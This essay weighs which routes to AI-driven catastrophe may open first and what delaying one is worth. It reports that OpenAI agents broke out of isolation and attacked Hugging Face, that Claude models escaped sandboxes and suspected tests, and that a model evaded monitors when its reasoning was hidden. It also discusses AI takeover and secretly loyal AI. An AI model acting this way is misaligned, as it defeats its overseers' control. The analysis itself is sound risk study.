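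*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, predicts that AI will eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers. Cheap programming would let companies fix bugs without giving up new features, and even a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works around the clock. In the short run, attackers may adopt the tools sooner. If that is right, a catastrophic cyberattack could be possible for a few years and then stop being possible, even if no one has found a permanent way to prevent it. Delaying the first serious attack would then be worth more than a comparison of two fixed dates suggests, because the route might close in the meantime.

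It is also unclear whether a cyberattack could end civilization. The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million (Bales 2025, *A polycrisis threat model for AI*). An attack that shut down a country's power for weeks would be far worse, but people would rebuild, and AI development would probably continue. Hacking ability may matter more as part of other routes. Someone could use it to steal a model that its developer keeps private, or an AI system could use it to escape.

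### AI systems acting without authorisation

In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

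The incident supplies evidence on several things a takeover would need. The agents could break into a real company and coordinate in large numbers, and the people in charge took days to find out. (What OpenAI did next belongs with the question of how extra time can backfire.)

It is much weaker evidence about motive. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to gain lasting control of anything. They also didn't have to overpower anyone determined to stop them. A takeover would require systems that keep their power after humans notice.

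*It's 2030* calls the milder kind of failure "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at its task, or break rules that any user would want it to keep, but whatever it does wrong is still connected with the task. If all models fail only in this way, people can use one AI system to watch another, because the two have different tasks and no shared goal to conspire over. The Hugging Face agents' misbehavior was connected with their task. But they also cooperated on a scale that should worry anyone relying on AI systems to watch each other, although they were all taking part in the same evaluation and none had the job of watching the others.

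In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity testing. Its later models have behaved better in tests. In November it reported on more than 1,800 scenarios set in a weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), where most problems could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

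This looks like rapid progress, but Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. That raises a serious doubt, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently elsewhere, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Current defences also depend on being able to read models' written reasoning, which may not last. Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching it. Opus 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 49% of the time on one test when the reasoning was hidden. If future models stop reasoning in a form that people can read, the takeover route could become possible sooner, even if the models get no better at hacking or planning.

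### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research would make other routes to catastrophe possible sooner, though they would not be a catastrophe in themselves. The evidence that this speedup has begun is mixed and has changed a good deal during 2026.

The most careful measurements found little evidence that AI speeds up programmers. METR (2026) timed experienced programmers on real tasks, with and without AI. In early 2025, they took 19% longer with AI. In a later round, returning programmers finished 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR warned in February that the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment no longer included some of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

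People's own estimates are larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and it had found in the earlier study that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started instead from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models of how a gain in one part of a job affects the whole. All of them implied that the average researcher's output had more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

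Doubling researchers' output may not double the speed of progress, because experiments also need computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

Anthropic's threshold concerns progress itself. In September, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had not crossed it, because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would reach 85%. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier version of this case, in Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research,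 partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

The newest evidence points more towards a real acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, with a range from 1.6 to 2.3. The estimate was for an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still said that its use of Mythos 5.2 did not double the pace, and Mowshowitz objected that METR's range couldn't rule out a doubling.

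A day after releasing that model, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. The rule covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. So the threshold has officially fallen, on the strength of a forecast. (Companies can also move dates back: Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.)

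Faster AI research would bring some routes forward more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts the largest gains in fields that need only reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Suppose a pandemic is two years away because attackers need that long to learn laboratory skills, however good their AI becomes, and a takeover is eight years away if AI research does not speed up. Faster research could then bring the takeover forward but not the pandemic.

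If AI research goes 1.9 times as fast, the takeover becomes possible after about 4.2 years, and stopping the pandemic delays the earliest possible catastrophe by just over two years instead of six. If research goes five times as fast, the takeover becomes possible after 1.6 years, before the pandemic. So the order of the routes may depend more on the speed of AI research than on anything a company can learn by testing today's models.

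### Seizure of power by people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check.

Davidson and colleagues focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. Someone would also need to control those systems. A head of state might replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty that they would keep after a government or army adopted them. Or a few people might have sole use of systems far more capable than everyone else's.

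No developer's threshold measures how close this route is, because the danger comes from who controls the systems and where they are used. The route could also become possible without any public evidence, because the systems' loyalties would be secret.

Less capable systems might be enough for people to seize power in some countries. *It's 2030* describes AI tax inspectors that a government orders to go after its opponents. They would not leak the order or resign over it. Such systems need to be reliable and widely used, but they don't need to outthink the best generals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, describes the danger as takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, which would put it years later. Both scenarios count as a seizure of power by people, but they have very different prerequisites.

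When a route becomes possible also depends on how people guard against other routes. Anthropic lets only approved organizations use Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards, which makes biological and cyber misuse harder. If governments went much further and kept the best models for themselves, they would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some leverage. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions can drift away from human interests without any AI system planning a takeover. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, for example when companies that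 no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the law.

This route requires AI that can compete with people in most roles, and strong incentives to use it. Votes and consumer choices must also lose their influence. None of these conditions requires AI that is smarter than everyone.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives one version with dates. In it, AI handles most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027 and join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. Solar panels then replace farmland because machines are better customers than people, and most of the remaining people starve. The story is an illustration, though its timing roughly agrees with Critch's own forecast.

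Slow routes are hard to date. Early in the story, AI advisers make some countries richer and better run, so anyone tracking prosperity would have seen improvement while people were giving up the power to change course. Companies can test a model before release, but nobody can test in advance how courts, voters and employers will respond to it. Statistics on how many firms use AI don't measure its influence, since managers may follow the AI's advice sometimes or always. The date of the point of no return also depends on the threshold someone picks.

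### Disagreement about the order

Critch expects early loss of control to come first, but other forecasts categorize the danger differently. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament rated biological risk as less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons. They were ranking probability, and a less likely danger can still come first. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT.

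*It's 2030* doubts that any single route will be responsible. Its best guess, if things go badly, is a "hot mess" of several causes. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government restricts new models to its own use, China begins a secret programme, and one side strikes first while it believes it has the lead. Bales defends a similar possibility, in which disinformation, inequality, new weapons and other harms make each other worse until together they amount to a catastrophe.

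If they are right, asking which route comes first may be a mistake, because one harm leads to the next. In the example, the terrorist attack led to the secret race and the first strike, so stopping it would do more than delay a later catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario with the reverse order, in which the pandemic comes last. A war between robotics companies and governments leads one company to release a disease. The company's robots build and run the laboratory, so it doesn't need people with practical laboratory skills.

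Judged only by what AI can do, cyberattacks are becoming possible first, with biological misuse and automated AI research close behind. The order in which these routes could end civilization is less clear. Cyberattacks alone probably couldn't, and no public evidence shows that a small group could yet make a deadly enough disease. Biological misuse still seems the most likely route to come before an AI takeover, because it could succeed with much weaker AI, but the takeover would come first if AI research sped up enough.

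| Route | What it needs | Latest evidence | How uncertain its place is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | AI that helps with practical work as well as planning; attackers with materials, access and a motive; weak screening | OpenAI's High rating and Anthropic's CB-1 label are both precautions; Anthropic puts Mythos 5.2 below CB-2; Hong and colleagues found no clear gain for novices with 2025 models | High: no public trial of 2026 models, and few forecasts of a civilization-ending disease |
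| Cyberattacks | AI that finds and exploits flaws faster than defenders repair them | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical; Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 below its top tier | Low for ability, high for whether an attack could be final |
| Takeover by AI systems | Ability to overpower people, a lasting motive to do so, and failed monitoring | The Hugging Face attack; far fewer sandbox escapes by Mythos 5.2, but more suspicion of tests | High: depends on the motives of future systems and the speed of AI research |
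| Automated AI research (brings other routes forward) | AI that does much of researchers' work, and enough computing power | METR's estimate of about 1.9 times at Anthropic; Anthropic counts its threshold as met on expected progress | Moderate: some acceleration is likely, but its size is in dispute |
| Seizure of power by people | AI that replaces soldiers and officials, under the control of a few | No direct measure; developers restrict some of their strongest models | Very high: secret loyalties would leave no public evidence, and weaker systems might be enough |
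| Gradual loss of influence | AI that competes with people in most roles, and institutions that stop needing them | Dated scenarios, but no agreed measure of human influence | Very high: the date depends on the threshold, and the process may have begun |

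## What a deferral is worth if the dangers continue, and if they end

If, as before, the takeover in year 8 is certain, stopping the pandemic in year 2 gains only six years. How much those years are worth depends on what victims lose in a catastrophe when another was already on the way. Philosophers have debated the same problem in the case of a single death.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a young cavalry officer in the charge of the Light Brigade. A soldier named Ivan shoots and kills him early in the charge. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer within a few seconds. Most people would say the officer lost decades of life, but Ivan's bullet seems to have deprived him of only those few seconds.

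### Seconds or decades

*Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), an essay on McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, sets out the standard account of why death is bad. A particular death harms someone if he would have had a better life overall without it, and the more good life he loses, the greater the harm. Accounts of harm based on this kind of comparison are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new paper criticising them.

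The difficulty is deciding what would have happened otherwise. In 1988 McMahan proposed imagining that the whole chain of causes leading to the death had not occurred. Without the Crimean War, neither Ivan nor Boris would have been shooting, so the officer lost a long life. McMahan contrasts him with Joe, a man in his late twenties who dies under a bus while carrying a symptomless disease that would have killed him within two months. Without the causes of the accident, Joe would still have had the disease, so he lost only two months.

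McMahan took a harder line in *The Ethics of Killing*. He argues there that someone who would soon have died of another cause doesn't suffer a serious harm in dying. Suppose a murderer kills a man whom a group of hit men would have killed later that day. To say that the murderer took a whole life from him, one has to imagine the hit men away too. If a bus would have hit him the following week, one has to imagine the bus away as well, and McMahan finds no satisfactory place to stop. He calls this the problem of the terminus. The man has lost a great deal, but the murder alone cost him only a few hours. (McMahan still thinks the murder is seriously wrong, because it fails to respect the victim.)

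*Where's the Harm in Dying?* offers a different account, in which death is harmful because it destroys a person's vital powers, the basic ones that all other human powers depend on. Losing them is a harm in the same way as losing one's sight. A man's powers are just as valuable if hit men are waiting nearby to kill him, so whoever murders him first does him the full harm of death. But the benefit of a rescue depends on how much longer the person lives. Someone who can save only one of two people has reason to choose the one with twenty years left over the one with ten.

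These theories disagree about how bad the death was but agree much more closely about what a rescuer achieves. McMahan's 1988 paper also considers doctors who could prevent a haemorrhage in a man dying of cancer. He says they should ask how the man would fare afterwards with the cancer still there. For the governments that check DNA orders, the equivalent question is how humanity would fare with the takeover still coming, and it would have six more years.

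The theories do differ on how much humanity would lose in the pandemic itself. The pandemic and the takeover grow out of the same rush to develop AI, much as both bullets came from the same war. By McMahan's 1988 test, humanity would therefore lose its whole future in the pandemic, whereas if the backup were an asteroid, the loss would be only six years. But checking DNA orders doesn't stop the rush to develop AI, so it gains six years in either case.

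### Six years for billions of people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive at the time, assuming none of them would have lived long enough to benefit much from humanity spreading into space. A six-year deferral would save 15% of that. For eight billion people, that is nearly 48 billion years of life, equivalent to about 600 million lives of 80 years.

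Some of what people value would gain little from a deferral. Six years would not help someone whose work depends on later generations. Hundreds of millions of children would be born during the deferral and die before they turned seven, and people who otherwise agree may disagree about whether these short lives are a gain.

The result is very different if possible future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom argues that an advanced civilization could settle the galaxies around ours, and on his most cautious estimate every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Even so, starting late loses far less than never starting, because galaxies last for billions of years. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

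Compared with numbers like these, six more years on Earth followed by extinction count for almost nothing. Someone who holds this view would still close route A, the pandemic, but almost entirely for the sake of the cases in which humanity also survives route B, the takeover.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on B. Suppose, as before, that A has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, so closing it prevents catastrophe from A in 30 worlds out of 100. The table shows the total years each living person gains across those 30 worlds, counting six years for each world that B later ends and 40 for each world that it doesn't.

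| Chance of B | Rescued worlds that B ends | Rescued worlds that survive | Years gained through deferral | Years gained through survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 108 | 480 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 1.5 | 171 | 60 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

If B is 60% likely, most of the gain to existing people comes from the worlds that survive, so closing A is valuable on both views for much the same reason. If B is 95% likely, about three quarters of the gain to existing people comes from the deferral. Their total gain is 61% smaller than in the first row, while the gain in final survival is 87.5% smaller. Closing A is worth practically nothing on the long-future view only if B is certain, and even then each person gets six more years.

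Bostrom argues that people who care mainly about those alive now would want advanced technology soon as well as safely, because people die of old age while they wait. The technology might keep some of them alive long enough to enjoy the distant future, and he thinks it would be unwise to put the chance below about 1%. He published a model of this trade-off in 2026. Delaying all routes raises this problem, but closing just one doesn't, because AI research and the medicine that might come from it then stay on schedule.

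### Barnett's objection to delay

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett cites this downside to argue against slowing AI down. He says the usual case for delay is that it would give people time to make AI safer, and that losing the long future would be so bad that even a small cut in the risk outweighs a long wait.

Barnett agrees that this kind of reasoning works for an asteroid that would wipe out all complex life. But AI systems that took over would still exist, and they might build a large and flourishing civilization. An impartial utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible and has no reason to care which species has it. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

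He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, such as by showing that AI systems would not be conscious or would care less than people do about well-being. He complains that supporters of delay rarely make these arguments in detail.

A deferral also affects people alive today. Barnett supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, and he assumes that medicine developed with AI could have saved them. The pause would then result in 680 million preventable deaths, about 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for removing a 1% chance of everyone dying.

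One critic accepted that, if future lives are given no weight, a pause must cut the risk by roughly one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but expected it to cut the risk by more. Barnett's result also depends heavily on his assumption about medicine. If AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, the pause would lead to the deaths of 0.83% of the population and be slightly better than not pausing.

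The critics objected more strongly on the subject of species. They said that Barnett had given no evidence for his strong claim that an AI civilization would be worth about as much as a human one. He answered that the uncertainty runs in both directions. They also said that people can expect to share many values with the next generation of humans, because they share genes and a culture, but can't expect the same of AI systems. Barnett replied that AI systems learn from human data, and that each generation of humans dies and gives way to another anyway.

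The point about values is stronger against a takeover than against AI in general, because systems that seized power from people would already have shown that they didn't share an important human value. But a future run by such systems could still have some worth, which is enough to change the comparison between A and B, because a takeover might leave a great many AI systems running and a pandemic that ended civilization would leave none.

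Suppose, in the example where B has a 60% chance, that a future run by AI systems is worth half as much as a human one. With A open, 28 worlds survive and 42 pass to AI systems, for a total value equal to 49 human futures. With A closed, 40 survive and 60 pass to AI systems, for a total equal to 70. Closing A therefore gains the equivalent of 21 human futures instead of 12. Someone who agrees with Barnett has more reason to stop the pandemic, though less reason to slow AI down.

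### If the danger never falls

All these sums end in year 8, so they leave out any routes to catastrophe that may open later. If another route opens six years later with the same 60% chance of catastrophe, the 28 surviving worlds fall to about 11, and one more such route leaves between four and five. Closing A raises these three numbers to 40, 16 and about six. But if routes keep opening at that rate, almost no world survives for long, whether or not anyone stops the pandemic.

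*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) examines what prevention is worth when danger continues. It builds on a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk, *r*, of extinction, after which nothing more of value happens. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

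If someone removes all of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries, the gain is exactly one century's value, *v*, however large or small the risk. The chance that the world needed saving is *r*. A saved world gets this century, worth *v*, and then faces the same future as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. Multiplying by *r* gives *v*. A higher risk makes it more likely that the world needed saving, but it also shortens the future that the saved world can expect, and the two effects cancel.

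Longer protection adds up in the same way, so *N* safe centuries are worth *N* centuries. The model also works in years. A civilization with a 5% chance of extinction every year, forever, would gain exactly six years' worth of value from six years of complete safety. Humanity gains the same amount in the story where the takeover is certain, even though the later catastrophe has a fixed date in that story and could come in any year in the model.

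Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%. This is awkward for anyone who argues that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because extinction is so likely.

The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, tests several assumptions that might avoid this result. One is that each century may be better than the last, because more people will be alive and they will live better. Such growth makes prevention worth more, but the increase is far greater if risk is low than if it is high. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a present century at 20% risk and 50 present centuries at 0.2%. If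 value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950.

Closing a route for good would instead reduce the risk in every century. Suppose one route accounts for half of a constant 20% risk. Closing it lowers the risk to 10% and raises the value of the future from four centuries to nine. A gain of five centuries is well worth having, but it is tiny compared with the billions of years in Bostrom's calculation. Even removing 90% of the risk in every century would gain only 45 centuries.

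### A time of perils

The value of a deferral changes if the danger eventually falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations may pass through a "time of perils" when they first acquire technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that some learn to control it while the rest die. Under this hypothesis, the risk of extinction stays high for a while and then becomes very low.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 20% next century, and 0.1% in every century after that. Removing all of this century's risk has a 20% chance of saving the world. A saved world has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, after which its future is worth 999 centuries. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 160 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, removing this century's risk would be worth one century.

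*High risk, low reward* gives results for a smaller achievement, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. The values are in centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the risk never fell, every figure would be 0.1. So the perils have to be short and the risk afterwards very low. The paper compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should try very hard to survive it. The other will be safe after a year, is almost certain to die first, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

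A century is a clumsy unit for AI because several routes to catastrophe might become possible within a decade. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* therefore rebuilds the model in years and lets protection last for any length of time. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to about 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for just five years gains about 29 years of value. If the risk had stayed at 0.2229% throughout, the gain would have been 2.5 years.

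Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall in this way. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Their reasoning therefore implies that the danger will grow unless humanity becomes much better at managing it.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither explains how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so steeply. One form of wisdom would be unity, with countries acting for everyone rather than only for themselves. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if either acted for the whole world, it would be caring about less than seven times as many people. That is a large increase, but pessimists need the risk to fall by a much larger factor. Another form would be patience. Governments can give future generations more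 of a voice, but voters may not tolerate a government far more patient than they are.

Thorstad takes an argument by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for a few centuries but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology. Work on safety can also create new dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim one at the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer that others pay.

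Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks together. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine an AI that could take control of the Earth and then be defeated by a few colonists on Mars.

These objections weaken particular arguments for the hypothesis but don't show that it is false, and even a modest chance that it is true greatly raises the value of removing this century's risk. Someone who assigns a 10% chance to the version with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk, should value removing this century's risk at about 17 centuries. With a 1% chance instead, the value would be 2.6 centuries. So a reader who finds Thorstad persuasive but isn't certain should still value final survival much more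 than they would under the constant-risk model.

### What could end the sequence

*High risk, low reward* sets aside one argument for the hypothesis, that AI itself might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad says this argument raises too many questions for one paper, but for routes that involve AI, it matters more than the argument about settling Mars.

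Trustworthy AI systems might design vaccines quickly, repair software before attackers found the flaws, and watch for dangerous uses of other AI systems. Getting past the takeover would then make every later route less dangerous. With route A closed, 40 worlds in 100 survive past year 8. If ten more routes follow and each has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, almost none of the 40 survive. If trustworthy AI cuts each route's chance to 1%, 36 of the 40 survive.

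This only works if the protection outlasts the systems that first provide it. People will keep building new AI systems, and having safe ones in year 8 doesn't guarantee that the ones built in year 20 will be safe. A single entity in charge of everything might be able to enforce good standards, but it would also have the powers that make a human takeover so dangerous.

Lasting institutions, such as a treaty with inspectors or an agency that licenses the most powerful systems, might do the same job. But they would have to be extremely reliable, because a risk of 0.1% per century means roughly one chance in 100,000 each year. If a treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century, and the old danger may then return. Few national constitutions have lasted more than two centuries. An institution that survived for one century would still be valuable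 if people used the time to build something better, though on the constant-risk model a century of complete safety adds only a century to the expected future.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests that the world may need much broader powers than a treaty on AI would provide. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nobody knows how to put a ball back. Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to get. If anyone could make one at home, a few people who wanted to destroy a city could cause a disaster.

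According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve their common problems, and some people will always have unusual motives. Bostrom considers several remedies and thinks a general one would require effective global governance and policing effective enough to catch people before they act.

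If Bostrom is right, closing routes one at a time doesn't end the sequence of dangers. DNA checks stop one kind of attack but don't help against the next black ball. A world with the powers Bostrom describes could handle many routes at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Those powers might require surveillance of everyone's private life, and Bostrom acknowledges that they could help a tyrant.

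### One careful project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, applies a similar argument to AI developers in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Even if the leading developer builds only a system too weak to hurt anyone, the knowledge and computer chips needed to build a stronger one keep spreading. He estimates that five others will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability. Building a safe but weak system, he argues, does nothing to stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

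Yudkowsky thinks that even if every powerful developer held back together, they would only postpone the disaster, because weaker developers would eventually catch up. In his view, only a worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software would remove the deadline. He argues that without one, the first project to control a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration is destroying all the world's advanced chips. He doesn't think a weak and safe system could carry out such an act.

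He is right about developers who don't affect one another. If the leader and the five followers each have a 90% chance of building AI safely, the chance that all six succeed is about 53%. Making the leader perfectly safe raises that to only about 59%, because the other five are as dangerous as before.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questions the need for a single decisive act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as helping with research on making later systems safe, providing convincing evidence of the risks, and taking up the economic and technical opportunities that a dangerous AI would otherwise use to grow quickly. If the leader in the example did enough of this to halve the risk from each of the five followers, the chance that everyone succeeds would rise to 77%.

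Christiano's reply works only if the leader's help arrives before the followers finish. With a six-month lead, safe AI would have that long to produce useful research and persuade rivals or governments to act on it. Even at 77%, a seventh developer could appear the following year and bring new risk, so the protection would have to keep improving as more people became able to build powerful systems.

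## When extra time lowers the later risk

A developer with a six-month lead could spend it making its strongest system safer. Governments could give everyone more time by agreeing to slow AI development. Either way, people face the background hazard while they wait, so how long they should wait depends on how large that hazard is and how quickly further work makes the later route less dangerous.

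### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a trade-off between background risk, which accumulates, and the one-off risk of launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

Call the yearly background hazard *h*, and call the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe *R*. The chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*ht*), so the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

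exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *R*(*t*)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research works, raises the second. Suppose *R* falls at a steady rate *r*. Differentiating the logarithm of the expression gives −*h* + *rR*/(1 − *R*). In other words, each extra year costs a fraction *h* of the chance of survival and adds a fraction *rR*/(1 − *R*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when

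*R* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, safety progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, and the background hazard is 1% a year. The first year of waiting cuts the launch risk from 50% to about 45%. This raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of a tenth, but adds a 1% chance of disaster during the wait. Under the rule, waiting should stop when the launch risk has fallen to 9%, which takes about 17 years. Another year would then cut the risk only from 9.1% to 8.2%, slightly too little to offset the hazard. About 84% of worlds last the 17 years and 91% of those survive the launch, so the overall chance of survival is about 77%.

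With a hazard of 5% a year, the same rule means stopping after about four years and launching at a risk of 33%. The final chance of survival is then about 54%.

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Final survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| 2% | 11 years | 17% | 67% |
| 5% | 4 years | 33% | 54% |
| 10% | None | 50% | 50% |

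Small errors in the launch date don't matter much. If the hazard is 1% a year, waiting 10 years gives a 74% chance of survival and waiting 25 years gives 75%. Misjudging the hazard is more serious. People who wait 17 years because they think the hazard is 1% a year, when it is 5%, have a 39% chance of survival, which is lower than if they had launched on the first day.

The answer also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears losing a war may put its own yearly hazard at 5% when humanity's is 1%. It would launch at a risk of 33%, while everyone else would want it to wait until the risk fell to 9%. If researchers then found a technique that cut today's risk from 60% to 40%, this government would launch four years earlier, still at a risk of 33%.

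Binder's rule counts the background hazard against waiting on the assumption that a successful launch would end it. If superintelligence would only reduce the hazard from 5% a year to 4%, people would face most of it whether they waited or not. Only the one percentage point that the launch removes would count against waiting, and the best wait would be 17 years instead of four. Anyone who argues for an early launch on the grounds that the world is dangerous therefore needs to show that the launch would make it much safer.

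Stephen McAleese considers the same trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Delay gives researchers longer to make superintelligence safe, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. Binder's rule also takes into account the rate of progress, *r*. If nobody knows how to make AI safer and *r* is zero, waiting is a loss even when the risk from AI is enormous.

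### Closing an early route makes waiting cheaper

In the earlier example, where the takeover was due in year 8 whatever anyone did, closing the pandemic route raised final survival by only 12 points. If people can choose when to take the dangerous step, closing the pandemic route also makes it less risky to wait longer.

Suppose AI-assisted pandemics account for four percentage points of a 5% yearly hazard, and DNA checks remove all four. If developers still launch after four years, the final chance of survival rises from 54% to 64%. If they take advantage of the lower hazard to wait 17 years, it rises to 77%, so more than half of the total gain comes from the longer wait.

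This second value disappears if competition forces someone to launch in year 4 anyway, or if safety research makes no progress. Work on pandemics, work on AI safety and the ability to delay a launch each make the other two more useful.

The best wait depends heavily on the size of the background hazard, and estimates of that are rough. Ord's figure of one in six for all risks over the next century, including AI, averages just under 0.2% a year. At that background hazard, the best wait in the example would be more than 30 years. But the hazard could be much higher than the century's average in the few years before a launch, when many people might have AI systems that are almost as capable.

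### Counting the people who die while they wait

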